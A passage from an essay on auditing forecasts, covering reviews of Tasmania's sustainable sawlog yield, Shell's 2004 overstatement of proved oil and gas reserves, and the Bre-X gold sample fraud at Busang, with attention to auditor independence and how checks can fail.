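Reviewers often did not clearly distinguish the two kinds of allowance, and Ferguson worried that they would count the same loss twice. For example, if planners have already deducted the streamside strips, a reviewer who raises the headroom to cover "spatial constraints" may deduct them again.

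Headroom also reflects how much risk a manager is willing to take. Two auditors who agree entirely about the forest can publish different yields because one wants more headroom, so a reader comparing two yields needs to know what each was before headroom was deducted. Ferguson roughly estimated that each 1% taken off the yield cost the agency about A$80,000 a year.

### West's claim about native forest

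West made his claim in the Independent Verification Group's *Report of the Chairman*, which he had written to brief ministers. The Tasmanian premier described it as West's personal view and not part of the commissioned work. Using the group's modelling, West put the sustainable yield of high-quality sawlogs from native forest at 156,800 cubic metres a year with 20% headroom, or 117,600 with 40%. The legal minimum of 300,000 was 1.9 to 2.6 times these amounts.

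Both of West's figures imply a yield of 196,000 a year before headroom, so even with no safety margin, the native forest in his estimate could not have supplied 300,000 a year indefinitely. West was right that native forest alone could not sustain the contracted harvests, and Burgman and Robinson agreed.

West's wording went a little further than his evidence. He wrote that native forests "have been and continue to be harvested" well above the sustainable yield, but he compared that yield with the volume the agency had promised to make available rather than the volume harvested. Ferguson's rough estimate of recent sales was 238,000 cubic metres a year, which is 1.5 to 2 times West's yields and still supports the claim, though less strongly. West also used "about double" for peeler billets, the logs that mills peel into sheets of veneer. His own numbers give a higher ratio, because the agency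 had contracted to supply 265,000 cubic metres and he put the native yield at 76,200 to 101,600. But the contract allowed the agency to source some of the billets from plantations and private forests, which he left out.

West told the Tasmanian Legislative Council's inquiry that his terms of reference covered only publicly owned native forest, and that his group had not investigated whether plantations could fill the gap. But the mandate he quotes in his own report was to verify "available native forest and plantation volumes", and Burgman and Robinson did model plantations. The narrow scope may therefore have been West's interpretation, although the committee could not decide whether he or the two governments were responsible for it.

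He did discuss plantations as a risk. He doubted that they would provide many high-quality sawlogs for at least 20 years, and cited an estimate that the agency had managed only 7,000 hectares of them in a way suited to that purpose. He feared that by the time anyone knew whether the plantation logs were good enough, the agency would have cut too much of the native forest to go back.

At West's higher figure, native forest yields about 15.7 million cubic metres over 100 years. Cutting 300,000 cubic metres a year for the first 20 years uses 6 million, which leaves about 121,000 a year for the other 80. The agency was therefore counting on plantations to supply about 179,000 a year to keep the total at 300,000. This calculation is rough because it ignores the effect of earlier cutting on growth.

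### Ferguson's verdict on the whole estate

Activists used West's report as evidence that Forestry Tasmania was logging unsustainably, and several people complained to PEFC, the body that endorses forest certification schemes. PEFC passed the complaints to NCSI, the firm that had certified the agency under the Australian Forestry Standard, and NCSI commissioned a review from Ferguson. Hickey said the agency had no part in choosing Ferguson. He worked from documents, including earlier reviews, the agency's internal studies and its reply to the complaints.

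Ferguson mainly asked whether the agency had broken the certification standard. The standard applies to a "defined forest area" that the manager specifies. In this case the area included 36,674 hectares of plantation, so a yield calculated without the plantation was irrelevant to compliance. Ferguson concluded that the 2007 calculation had met the best practice of its time and that the agency had regulated its harvest consistently with the standard.

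He also objected to treating the native forest as a separate unit. The agency's explicit strategy was to move quickly from old native forest to regrowth and plantations, so it planned to cut more native timber at first and less later. West's figures spread the native harvest evenly over a century, which the agency never planned to do. A model that includes plantations will produce a different schedule even for the native forest, because the agency can cut native timber sooner if it expects plantation timber to follow.

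This is a good reason to reject West's figures as a test of compliance, but it doesn't resolve his worry, because the faster harvest makes sense only if the plantation timber arrives and somebody can use it. Ferguson agreed with West that the supply of plantation logs needed to be "better resolved", and thought it would take another ten to perhaps twenty years to find out whether mills and their customers would accept them. He suggested that plantations might need 30% headroom for the next 20 years, whereas the agency seems to have applied none.

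West had therefore shown that native forest alone could not sustain the required supply, and Ferguson had shown that the standard allowed the agency to count on plantations as well. These findings were compatible, even though West had found overcutting and Ferguson had found none. Neither had established that the plantations would supply the wood expected of them, so that part of the forecast still needed an audit.

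### Ferguson's own arithmetic

Ferguson found a mistake in Burgman and Robinson's headroom example. They described the 56% as the share of the area that crews could harvest, but the agency applied headroom to volume. A cut in volume leaves the area unchanged, so their figure overstated the loss of land.

He then added his own calculation, using a rule that he called very crude. Under this rule, a cut in a forest's area reduces its sustainable yield by up to twice that percentage, while a cut in volume reduces it by at most the same percentage. He concluded that a 20% cut in area plus a 30% cut in volume would reduce the yield by 42%. Simple multiplication gives a reduction of 44%. If the area cut counts double, as his rule allows, 42% of the yield remains (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42) and the reduction is 58%. He may have confused the share left with the share lost. A page later he applied the same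 rule the other way round and suggested that an area cut might have only half the effect of an equal cut in yield.

None of this affects his conclusion about the standard, which didn't depend on the rule. But nobody should use the 42% figure.

His advice on wildfire was better. Fire destroys years of growth in young stands of sensitive species but does much less harm to mature, fire-tolerant forest, so a uniform margin holds back too much wood in the mature forest and too little in the young stands. On his illustrative figures, a 10% margin across the estate would be better split into about 2% for the fire-tolerant forest and a little over 20% for the rest. He also wanted the agency to replace subjective margins with probabilities, such as a volume it would have a 90% chance of being able to supply. That would give a later auditor something much more definite to score.

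### What the parliamentary inquiry concluded

The committee examined only West's first key finding, on sustainable yield. It heard from West, Forestry Tasmania and the state's forest practices regulator, and received one written submission, from an industry association. In November 2012 it concluded that the finding was ambiguous, that outsiders had taken it out of context, and that West had not been criticising Forestry Tasmania. West had said much the same at his hearing, but he had also said that he knew of nobody who disputed that the required supply was well above what public native forest could sustain. The committee left this out of its findings.

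The findings were also selective about Ferguson. They correctly record that he made no adverse findings on the agency's yield practices under the standard, but he had also written that the calculation "merits improvement" and that parliament needed to amend the law behind it. He thought the 300,000 minimum prevented the agency from applying the standard's principles properly. He recommended dropping the minimum, calculating the highest yield the forest could sustain, and considering a gap of 10 to 20 years while a new industry developed around plantation timber. If the plantations could not meet the veneer contracts, he expected the agency to renegotiate the contracts promptly. The committee quoted some of this in the body of its report but left it out of the findings.

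### From 300,000 to 137,000 cubic metres

In 2013 parliament lowered the minimum from 300,000 to 137,000. This did not follow Ferguson's main recommendation, since the agency still had to make a minimum amount available.

The fall of 54% does not measure the error in the earlier forecast, because both numbers were legal minimums and the second followed negotiations over how much forest to protect. In July 2012 Hickey had told the committee that the new level depended on "where governments land", and mentioned 155,000 as a possibility. West's range covered native forest alone, whereas the agency now expects more than half of the 137,000 to come from plantations from 2027, so the fact that 137,000 falls within his range does not prove him right.

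West estimated that the reserves environmental groups wanted, about 569,000 hectares, would reduce the native sawlog yield by only 8,700 cubic metres a year, from 117,600 to 108,900. But he assumed that with so much forest protected, headroom, the safety margin deducted from the modelled yield, could fall from 30–40% to about 10%. A yield of 108,900 after 10% headroom implies 121,000 before it, compared with 196,000 before 40% headroom without the new reserves. By this calculation, the reserves would remove about 38% of the modelled timber, or about 27% if headroom started at 30%, but the smaller safety margin would offset most of that loss in the yield estimate.

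There was also forecasting error. Brack audited the agency's 2017 and 2022 forecasts, and his statement in Sustainable Timber Tasmania's *Sustainable high quality eucalypt sawlog supply* (2017) describes the agency's original assumptions about plantation growth as biased. The agency had since replaced them with measurements and aerial laser surveys. Neither forecast shows how much of the fall from 300,000 came from lost land and how much from corrected errors.

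The change between 2017 and 2022 is easier to interpret because the agency managed 821,000 hectares in both years. The table gives the figures in cubic metres, and the 2017 plantation figures are sums for two species.

| | 2017 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Total sawlog yield per year | at least 137,000 | at least 137,000 |
| Native forest, from 2027/28 | 73,000 | 58,000 |
| Plantations, from 2027/28 | 75,000 | 79,000 |
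| Plantations, from the late 2060s | 78,000 | 136,000 |
| Headroom, from 2022/23 | 10% | none |
| Timber standing at the start | 41 million | 35 million |
| Timber standing after 90 years | 58 million | 43 million |

The headline figure stayed at 137,000, but almost everything used to calculate it changed. The 2017 figure for native forest already allowed for 10% headroom, so the model must have produced about 81,000 before that deduction. The comparable figure for 2022 is 58,000, about 28% lower. Some of the fall reflects new policy, since the agency had stopped clearfelling coupes that contain any old-growth forest and was leaving more large trees standing. The agency doesn't say how much of the fall these changes explain.

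The agency introduced a 10% safety margin, or headroom, in its 2014 forecast. By 2017 it had used up the whole margin in the north of the state for the years up to 2021/22, and all but 2% in the south. In 2022 it removed the headroom. A safety margin is meant to be used when something goes wrong, but anyone following only the 137,000 figure would not have known that it was gone.

Meanwhile, the forecast of wood supply from plantations in the late 2060s rose by about three-quarters, partly because the agency now assumes that selective breeding will make future plantings grow better. As in the American forest plans, part of the forecast supply comes from trees that nobody has planted yet.

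Brack's verdict did not register these changes. In both years he found the data, models and methods "reasonable and adequate for purpose", and his published summary for 2022 doesn't mention headroom. He had also taken part in the audits of 1996, 2002, 2007 and 2011, and based the later ones on that earlier work, so a run of passes from him counts for less than the same number from separate auditors. (Whether it matters that the audited party engages the auditor is a question for the experiment in Gujarat.)

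His specific comments are much more useful than his verdicts. In 2017 he reported that the agency had only four people trained to measure trees for its strategic inventories, and that a lack of aerial photography had delayed the data used to calibrate its forecasts. In 2022 he reported that staff had measured the pruned and thinned plantations before harvest, which made the estimates very reliable for the short to medium term. But they had not developed the new growth models needed for confidence in the longer term, the period for which the plantation forecast had risen most.

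### The shift to plantation timber in 2027

The part of the forecast that reviewers called uncertain in 2012 will soon have its first large test. In *Independent Review of the Tasmanian RFA 2017-22*, written for Australia's Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry, Vanclay (2025) expects a major reduction in the native harvest in 2027 and a corresponding increase from plantations. The change falls outside the years he was reviewing, but he included it because the whole supply chain urgently needs to prepare. In its *Statement of Corporate Intent 2025-26* (2025), the agency, Sustainable Timber Tasmania, also forecasts a significant fall in the native timber available after 2027.

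The shift had barely begun by mid-2025. Crews harvested 324 hectares of hardwood plantation and 5,480 hectares of native forest in 2024-25, according to Sustainable Timber Tasmania's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Area is only a rough guide to volume, since crews left part of the timber standing on most of the native land. Sustainable Timber Tasmania also had to find customers. Its *Half Yearly Report 2025-26* (2026) describes continuing talks with shortlisted buyers of plantation timber, while most native contracts expire in June 2027. The new long-term contracts will run until 2040, according to Sustainable Timber Tasmania's *Sale of Tasmanian Native Forest Sawlogs to Victorian Sawmills* (2026).

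Sales alone will not show whether the forecast was right. Between 2016/17 and 2020/21 the agency supplied an average of 119,000 cubic metres a year, against the 137,000 it said was available. It attributes such variations mainly to demand, and could give the same explanation if mills don't want the plantation logs. In 2012 the state's forest industry association accepted that pruned plantation logs could meet the legal definition of a high-quality sawlog, but considered most of the plantations, which are *Eucalyptus nitens*, unsuitable for traditional sawn timber. The agency's forecast covers what the forest can grow, not whether supplying it would be profitable. The forecast could therefore be right about the number of qualifying logs even if sawmills run short of timber they can use.

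An auditor could test the forecast separately from the doubts about whether the industry could use the wood by extending the coupe comparison to plantations. For each plantation felled, the agency would publish the sawlog volume it had predicted, the volume that met the definition, and the volume that mills bought. It would count against the forecast if less wood met the definition than the agency had predicted, while wood that met the definition but went unsold would support the doubts about the industry.

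## Shell and the auditing of oil and gas reserves

Tasmania's wood supply forecast covered how much timber the forest could grow, but not whether anyone could sell it at a profit. American rules for reporting oil and gas reserves cover both supply and sales. A company may report oil or gas as "proved reserves" only if it is reasonably certain of extracting it under current conditions, which include having a market for it. Between January and May 2004, the Royal Dutch/Shell group announced that 4.47 billion barrels of its proved reserves, about 23% of the total it had reported for the end of 2002, did not meet this definition. (These are barrels of oil equivalent, a unit that converts gas into the amount of oil with the same energy.) Shell had claimed certainty too early. The oil and gas were still there, and the company expected to report about 85% of these barrels as proved again within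 a decade.

### Proved reserves as a forecast

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives the definition of proved reserves that applied at the time in its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004) against Shell. They were the quantities that geological and engineering data "demonstrate with reasonable certainty to be recoverable" from known reservoirs, at the prices and costs on the date of the estimate. Proved reserves are therefore a forecast conditional on those prices and costs. If the oil price halves, some fields stop being worth producing and their reserves leave the total, even if the geological estimates were right. Companies now use the average of first-of-the-month prices over a year, as in the reserves report of Mewbourne Energy Partners (2023), an American oil and gas partnership.

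Engineers estimate reserves field by field and add up the results. Some make a single best estimate for each field, while others calculate a range of outcomes and their probabilities. Suppose a field has a 90% chance of yielding at least 60 million barrels and a 50% chance of yielding at least 100 million. Under the current rules, its proved reserves are about 60 million barrels, though the company may well plan its pipelines around 100 million. Shell called the larger figure "expectation" reserves.

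In 2000 and 2001 the SEC's staff explained that if estimates are reasonably certain, later revisions should be upward much more often than downward. An auditor can test a company's estimates against this without knowing any geology, by counting upward and downward revisions and excluding those caused by price changes. The staff also wanted evidence that a company was committed to developing a remote field, such as signed sales contracts or approved spending, which an auditor can check from documents.

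### Why managers wanted a high figure

Investors watched the reserves replacement ratio, which is the proved reserves a company adds in a year divided by what it produces. A company that produces 100 barrels and adds 80 has a ratio of 80%, so its reserves are shrinking. Shell reported a ratio of 100% for the five years from 1998 to 2002, but the correct figure was about 80%.

The law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell investigated the affair for Shell's audit committee, and Shell published the firm's summary in *The report to the Group Audit Committee and the reserves recategorisation review* (2004). The summary quotes a November 2003 email in which Walter van de Vijver, the head of exploration and production, called that year's ratio the most important influence on the share price. Reserves also counted in the "scorecards" used in setting managers' pay. Davis Polk recommended removing reserves from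 the scorecards, however little money was involved, because people at Shell believed including them affected behaviour. Correcting the reserves lowered reported earnings by just over $100 million a year, less than 1%.

The SEC's figures show how the excess grew and what it did to the ratio.

| Year | Reserves removed (billion barrels) | Share of reported total | Replacement ratio, reported | Replacement ratio, corrected |
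|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 3.13 | 16% | – | – |
| 1998 | 3.78 | 18% | 182% | 134% |
| 1999 | 4.58 | 23% | 56% | −5% |
| 2000 | 4.84 | 25% | 69% | 50% |
| 2001 | 4.53 | 24% | 74% | 97% |
| 2002 | 4.47 | 23% | 117% | 121% |

In 2001 and 2002, the corrected reserve replacement ratio was higher than the reported one. The ratio counts only the change in reserves during the year, so an old overstatement doesn't raise it, and a company that relies on doubtful reserves to keep it high has to keep adding them. When the company removes those reserves, the whole reduction falls in one year. Shell was producing about 1.4 billion barrels a year, so removing a single field of 550 million barrels would have cut that year's ratio by about 40 percentage points.

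### Australia, Nigeria and Oman

That field was Gorgon, off north-west Australia. Explorers had found gas there in 1980, and in 1997 Shell reported more than 550 million barrels as proved because a possible buyer had shown interest. Shell had no sales contract, no firm development plan and no final decision to invest. The Asian economic crisis then weakened the market, and Shell learned that none of its partners in Gorgon had reported any proved reserves there. When the field's operator found more gas in 1999, Shell declined to add it because there was no market, but kept reporting the original volume. In 2000 regional managers asked about removing Gorgon gradually, using new reserves from another field to offset the reduction, but those reserves never appeared. By late 2002 staff were calling Gorgon a "dodgy" booking. One of the officials in charge of compiling the reserves told Davis Polk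 that the booking had been "too big to swallow".

Shell's onshore licences in Nigeria were due to expire, so it could count as reserves only what it would produce before then. Its planners assumed steep rises in output that depended on a more stable economy and larger production quotas. In a presentation in January 2000, managers were warned that the forecasts seemed to have been "reverse engineered" to support the reserves. In 2003 reviewers found 750 million barrels that no project in the business plan supported, and then another 800 million from projects that were not far enough advanced. Lawyers had meanwhile advised Shell that it had the equivalent of a legal right to extend the licences. That advice weakens the objection about expiry, but Shell still lacked sufficiently advanced projects to support those barrels.

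The Omani reserves came partly from a change of method. In 1998 Shell told its operating units to raise proved reserves in mature fields to the expectation figure. This had some logic, since engineers know more about a field that has been producing for years, but several units skipped the detailed analysis needed to justify the increase. The change added more than 1.2 billion barrels across the group by 2001. Shell's only public explanation was one sentence saying it had "refined" its estimation methods. In Oman the change added 251 million barrels at the end of 2000, and production began to fall steeply a few months later. Shell eventually removed 393 million barrels of reserves there, of which 249 million had no identified project behind them.

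Australia, Nigeria and Oman together account for about 50% to 90% of the excess, depending on the year. An auditor could have found most of it without drilling, by asking for the contract, investment decision or project behind each of the largest entries.

### Shell's reserves auditor

Shell had a reserves auditor, a retired Shell petroleum engineer who worked part-time, without staff, and was responsible for checking operations around the world. He visited each operating unit about once every four years. He had little training in the SEC's rules and no power to make anyone follow them, and he reported to the managers of exploration and production, whose figures he was auditing.

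The auditor rated each unit he visited as good, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. From January 1999 until September 2003 he never rated a unit unsatisfactory, although between 23% and 25% of the group's reported reserves failed to qualify at the end of each year from 1999 to 2002. Directors could therefore learn almost nothing from a rating of good or satisfactory.

His written comments were much better, as Brack's were in Tasmania. In February 2000 he reported that Nigeria could support its reserves only with "significant aspirational upturns" in production. He repeated his concerns about Nigeria in his next two annual reports. In January 2002 he wrote that Shell's practice for new fields was sometimes too lenient compared with the SEC's guidance. Managers stopped adding reserves in Nigeria but removed none.

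He also contributed to the problem. The SEC found that he sometimes let reserves stand because he was more optimistic about a project than the local managers. At other times he advised managers to submit development plans they were unlikely to carry out, so that they could report reserves for uneconomic projects. In October 2000 he supported keeping the Gorgon reserves when local technical staff favoured removing them.

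Independence seems to have been the first condition for an informative audit to fail. The auditor could see the data and was competent enough to identify the Nigerian problem about a year after he started. But he told the investigators that when he pointed out conflicts with the SEC's rules in his early years, the reserves coordinator and the operating units "called [him] back" and argued that only Shell's own guidelines bound them, so the people he audited narrowed the scope of his audits. Shell's guidelines did not require a sales contract or an investment decision until September 2003, so an auditor who checked Gorgon against them had much less reason to object. He said that if he had insisted on the SEC's rules, he would have broken with all his predecessors and probably lost his job.

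The auditor's lack of authority mattered later, when managers were free to ignore his warnings. Davis Polk put more weight on his lack of resources and concluded that one part-time employee could not have been an effective check, however vigorous. That is surely right about his coverage, since he couldn't have examined hundreds of fields. But he had found one of the largest errors without any staff, and it still stayed in the accounts for four years.

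### The penalties and Watts's defence

Shell settled with the SEC in August 2004 without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $120 million penalty and agreed to spend $5 million on a compliance programme. In 2010 the SEC began distributing about $113.5 million to more than 84,000 recipients (SEC, 2010). Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) fined Shell £17 million. Its announcement, carried by Mondo Visione as *UK's Financial Services Authority Fines Shell £17,000,000 For Market Abuse* (2004), notes that shares in Shell's British parent company fell 7.5% on the day of the first disclosure, a loss of about £2.9 billion in market value.

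Van de Vijver and the group's chairman, Sir Philip Watts, resigned in March 2004 at the boards' request. Watts had run exploration and production until 2001, and his lawyers disputed the FSA's account in a letter that Mondaq published as *Letter from Sir Philiip Watts to the FSA* (2004). They wrote that he was not told in any of the warnings that the reserves were false or that Shell should remove any, and that some of the reserves dated from as early as 1986, long before he took charge. In November 2005 the FSA ended its enquiries into individuals without taking action, as Mondo Visione reported in *UK's Financial Services Authority Closes Enquiries Into Shell Individuals* (2005).

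In December 2002 KPMG, one of the two firms that audited Shell's accounts, confirmed in a three-page opinion that the reserves auditor was competent and independent. Watts's lawyers offered this as a reason to trust the reserves auditor, but his independence is hard to reconcile with his reporting line. The letter quotes the FSA's view that KPMG's own review was not an audit of the reserves. Shell's chief financial officer said she had relied on the internal assurance process and on the external auditors. Directors therefore had several layers of checking, but few of the people doing the checking had compared Gorgon with the SEC's definition, and those who had did not get Gorgon removed.

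### The engineers' standards

An outside auditor could have followed the standards for estimating and auditing reserves that the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) first issued in 1977. The standards are voluntary, and the SPE does not penalise anyone for ignoring them. Goodnight Midstream's *Expedited Motion for Reconsideration* (2024) includes part of the 2019 revision as an attachment.

The auditor reviews the main facts and assumptions behind somebody else's estimate and gives an opinion on the methods, the quality of the data, the thoroughness of the work, the classification of the reserves, and whether the quantities are reasonable. Classification includes deciding whether a volume counts as proved, which Shell got wrong. An auditor normally needs at least ten years' practical experience, including five in charge of reserves work, plus a relevant degree or professional licence.

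The SPE asks outside consultants to be independent and company employees to be objective. Independence mainly means that the consultant has no financial stake in the client and no fee that depends on the audit's result, though the client may still choose and pay the consultant. To be objective, an employee must work outside the operating business and be free to report problems to the top of the company. Shell's auditor reported to the business he was checking, so he would have failed that test.

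Auditors may accept much of a company's data without verifying it, including production records, costs, prices and ownership shares, unless something makes them suspicious. In a letter on the Brazilian company 3R Petroleum, the consultancy GaffneyCline (2021) says it based its audit on estimates and information from 3R and ran the tests it considered necessary. Such an audit re-estimates reserves using the company's data, so it gives little protection against falsified samples like those at Bre-X. It would have worked better at Shell, where the data were mostly real and the problem was how Shell had classified them.

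### What a 10% tolerance allows

Different engineers will arrive at different numbers, so the standards need a tolerance. The SPE's 2007 edition set it at plus or minus 10%. Depending on the assignment, the auditor can apply it to a single field, a region or the company's whole total. In practice the opinion often covers only the total. *Reserves Audits*, a description of the service by the large consulting firm Ryder Scott, says the purpose is to give an opinion on whether the estimates are reasonable "in the aggregate".

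An audit of Shell's total reserves could have missed errors that an audit of each field would have caught. Shell had reported about 19.4 billion barrels for the end of 2002. If an auditor had estimated 17.6 billion, Shell's total would have been about 10% higher and would just have passed, even though the auditor could not support nearly 1.8 billion of those barrels. That is more than three times the 550 million barrels reported for Gorgon. The total could also have passed with all 1.55 billion barrels in question in Nigeria included, provided that everything else was right. An auditor who tested each field would have put Gorgon's proved reserves at zero, so the 550 million barrels reported there would have failed under any percentage tolerance.

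Testing the total would still have caught Shell's errors, because together they put the total about 30% above the correct figure. The test is weaker in smaller cases, where a company has bad estimates for only one or two of its many fields.

A 10% tolerance is far too wide to protect the replacement ratio. An error that enters the reserves during a year changes that year's ratio by the error divided by production. At the end of 2003 Shell's reserves were enough for 10.2 years at its current rate of production, so an error of 10% in the reserves would change the ratio by

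0.10 × 10.2 = 1.02, or about 100 percentage points

Shell's ratio for 2003 was about 60%. A company with that ratio could move from an accurate total one year to a total 10% too high the next, pass both audits, and report a ratio of about 160%. It could do this only once, because an excess that stays the same doesn't raise later ratios. But once may be enough to get a company through a bad year. An investor who cares about the ratio would need the auditor to check the year's additions separately.

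### What companies can buy, and what they must disclose

Companies can choose how much checking to pay for. The lightest option is a process review, which gives no opinion on the amount of reserves. A reserves audit gives an opinion, though the auditor may study some properties closely and accept the company's work on others. The most thorough option is to have a consultant prepare the estimate. The company also chooses whether an audit covers a few named fields or everything it owns. The work done in an audit varies too. Ryder Scott lists six tasks, from a general risk assessment to detailed testing, and says that an audit may focus on several of them.

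The SEC does not require an outside audit, but under rules it adopted in 2008, a company that says an outside firm prepared, audited or process-reviewed its reserves must file that firm's report. The report must include the share of the company's reserves it covers and describe the methods, data, assumptions and conclusions. A reader can therefore tell whether "audited" meant all the company's fields or only a few. Mewbourne Energy Partners' report gives its coverage as 100% of the managing company's net proved reserves, although the consultant took that percentage from the company.

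The definition of proved reserves is also tighter than it was when Shell reported its Gorgon field as proved. SPE's *Module 3 SEC Guidance for Reserves Reporting* (2018), a set of training slides, explains that undrilled locations now count only if the company has adopted a plan to drill them within five years, unless specific circumstances justify longer. Shell still had not decided to develop Gorgon seven years after reporting it as proved. The deadline lets an auditor score a company's old plans by counting how many of the promised wells it drilled.

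Outsiders often can't see the full reports. In 2024 Goodnight Midstream and Empire were in a dispute before New Mexico's oil regulator, and Empire claimed that it could recover at least 270 million barrels from a rock formation called the San Andres. Goodnight asked for Empire's reserves reports, suspecting that Empire was telling its investors and banks something different. The commission's chairman refused because the reports concerned Empire's finances rather than the technical issues, and Goodnight asked him to reconsider. Its lawyers conceded that the reports might not settle the matter, because the San Andres shares an official oil pool with the formation above it and it was unclear whether the reports gave separate figures. A competent audit of a combined figure could still fail to show whether the San Andres held any recoverable oil.

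### Whether outside audits improve the estimates

Shell's correction of its reserves gives some evidence of what outside reviewers add. After an internal review, Shell announced a reduction of 3.9 billion barrels in January 2004. It then brought in Ryder Scott to help examine almost 300 fields, which held about 90% of its reserves. By April, the reduction for 2002 had grown to 4.35 billion barrels, and Shell had adjusted its estimates for almost 100 fields in three months. Most of the volume announced in April depended on how engineers interpreted seismic surveys, well data and reservoir models.

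Shell's own staff had found roughly nine-tenths of the excess once their managers wanted to know, and the review with outside help mostly added technical corrections. This fits the view that Shell had lacked independence more than expertise. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the outsiders came second and could only find what was left. Everyone involved also had strong reasons to be strict by then.

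In a comparison of many companies, those with outside auditors might later revise their reserves down less often even if the audits had no effect. Companies decide for themselves whether to hire an auditor, and careful ones may be more likely to hire one. Suppose that audits have no effect, that half of companies are careful and half careless, and that careful companies have to make a large downward revision 10% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time. If 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones hire an auditor, then 14% of audited companies will make such a revision, against 26% of the rest.

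The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Shell called in outside engineers after discovering a huge error, so a simple comparison would count it as an externally reviewed company with a very large downward revision. Banks often require a reserves report before they lend, so companies with outside reports may also carry more debt. Comparing share prices has the same problem, because investors who put a higher value on an audited company may be responding to its size or management. Comparing Shell before and after 2004 would not help much either, because the company changed its guidelines, training, pay scorecards and reporting lines at about the same time.

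A better test would assign outside auditors by something other than the company's own preference, such as a rule that applies only above a certain size. It would also separate the effect of hiring an outsider from the effect of letting the company choose which one. Purvis (2017), a petroleum engineer, raised the problem of independence and moral hazard in reserves audits in a talk to fellow engineers. He expected the auditors of company accounts to question reserves engineers much more closely, and thought they might start hiring engineering firms themselves. The company would then no longer choose the engineer who checks its reserves, but it would still choose the accountants who hire that engineer.

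## Bre-X: an independent estimate built on the company's own samples

Auditors of oil reserves accept many of a company's data without checking them, which is safe only if the data are real. The data were false at Bre-X Minerals, a Calgary exploration company that reported a huge gold deposit at Busang, in Indonesian Borneo. An outside engineering firm calculated how much gold the deposit held from Bre-X's rock samples, but someone had been adding gold to them. The fraud came out in the spring of 1997, after two other firms drilled their own holes and found almost nothing.

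### How engineers estimate a gold deposit

Large gold deposits may contain only a few grams of gold in each tonne of rock, so a company has to drill to find out what it owns. A hollow drill bit cuts out a long cylinder of rock, called a core. Geologists record the rock types, divide the core into short lengths, and normally have each length sawn in half. The company keeps one half in case anyone wants to check it. Workers crush the other half, and a laboratory measures its gold content in grams per tonne. This measurement is called an assay.

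The holes may be fifty metres or more apart, and nobody samples the rock between them. The estimator therefore divides the deposit into blocks and works out a grade for each block from the assays around it, which is called interpolation. In one simple method, an assay counts for less the further it is from the block. Suppose a block is 50 metres from a hole that assays 3 grams per tonne and 100 metres from one that assays 1.5. The nearer hole gets twice the weight:

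block grade = (2 × 3 + 1 × 1.5) / 3 = 2.5 grams per tonne

If the block weighs 65,000 tonnes, it holds 162,500 grams of gold, or about 5,200 troy ounces. The estimator adds up the blocks to get the total. Real estimates use many more holes and more elaborate weights, but they still depend on the assays.

An outside engineer who does this calculation relies on the company for almost all the earlier work. The company chooses where to drill and hires the crew. Its geologists describe the rock, which affects how far the engineer can extend a grade from one hole towards the next. Its staff bag, store and ship the samples. The laboratory is usually a separate business, but it can measure only what is in the bags. The company then gives the engineer a database of the results. The engineer can catch copying errors by comparing the database with the laboratory's certificates, but this won't reveal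 tampering with the samples, because the certificates correctly report what was in the bags when the laboratory tested them.

In the example, a second engineer with the same two assays would also get 2.5 grams per tonne. One using a different method might get 2.3 or 2.7. Neither would get zero, even if the ground held no gold. Faking a grade of 2.5 grams per tonne in a ten-kilogram sample takes only 25 milligrams of gold.

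### From 45 million ounces to almost none

Kilborn Pakar Rekayasa, an engineering firm, did the resource calculations for Busang. Kilborn's preliminary feasibility study put the deposit at about 646 million tonnes of rock at 2.19 grams of gold per tonne, or about 45 million ounces, according to SMEDG (1997), a geologists' newsletter. *Falsification and misrepresentation taint Bre-X*, an account of the exposure in the trade paper The Northern Miner, gives Bre-X's last estimate as 889 million tonnes at 2.5 grams per tonne, which is about 71 million ounces. Bre-X also made much looser claims of up to 200 million ounces. The stock market valued the company at around $6 billion at its peak.

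Freeport-McMoRan Copper & Gold, a large mining company that planned to join the project, checked it before committing. Its geologists noticed problems before they drilled. The Northern Miner's *R. vs. Felderhof*, a commentary on a later trial, recounts that the databases held by Bre-X, the laboratory and Kilborn had different numbers of samples. Repeat assays of the same crushed rock also varied so widely that Freeport considered the results unusable.

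Freeport then drilled seven holes in February and March 1997. The first four were twin holes, drilled right beside earlier ones to pass through nearly the same rock. The Northern Miner's *Busang audit expected May 5* reports that Freeport found only "insignificant" gold. Bre-X's share price collapsed when this was announced on 27 March.

Bre-X had meanwhile hired Strathcona Mineral Services, a Toronto consulting firm, to audit the drilling. At their first meeting, on 19 March, a Bre-X representative asked Strathcona's head, Graham Farquharson, whether the data could have come from tainted samples. Farquharson thought this "most unlikely" because there were so many samples, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Bre-X Collapses*.

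Strathcona drilled six twin holes. It followed the earlier drilling and sampling procedures closely, but guarded the samples against tampering and sawed the cores in half. For its interim report, it took 175 samples from the places where Bre-X's results suggested gold was most likely, and sent them to three laboratories. The highest result was 0.3 grams per tonne, about an eighth of the average grade Bre-X had claimed for the whole deposit.

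Strathcona concluded that there was "virtually no possibility" of an economic gold deposit in Busang's main zone and that somebody had falsified many thousands of samples. Bre-X released the findings on Sunday 4 May. Its shares opened at 6 cents on the Toronto exchange two days later.

### Why Strathcona could detect the fraud

While Strathcona was at work, Bre-X asked Kilborn to run a separate check. Kilborn sent crushed core from Busang to three laboratories, which reported similar amounts of gold. Strathcona also used three laboratories, and all three found almost none. One laboratory, Indo Assay, took part in both checks and had done Bre-X's original assays. Strathcona found that Indo Assay's work had been good throughout.

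The two checks reached opposite results because Kilborn used material that Bre-X had already handled. Three honest laboratories would find gold in that material whether Busang was rich or somebody had added the gold. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and more laboratories would not have raised it. Strathcona took its samples straight from the ground and guarded them itself. If Bre-X's assays had been genuine, those samples would probably have contained plenty of gold, so finding almost none was strong evidence that the assays were not genuine.

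An honest, competent and independent firm would have produced much the same estimate from Bre-X's assays whether or not there was gold at Busang. For a reader who already knew the assays, Kilborn's original estimate could therefore show whether Bre-X had calculated correctly, but it gave no further evidence that the gold existed. Strathcona avoided this weakness of re-estimation by taking new measurements.

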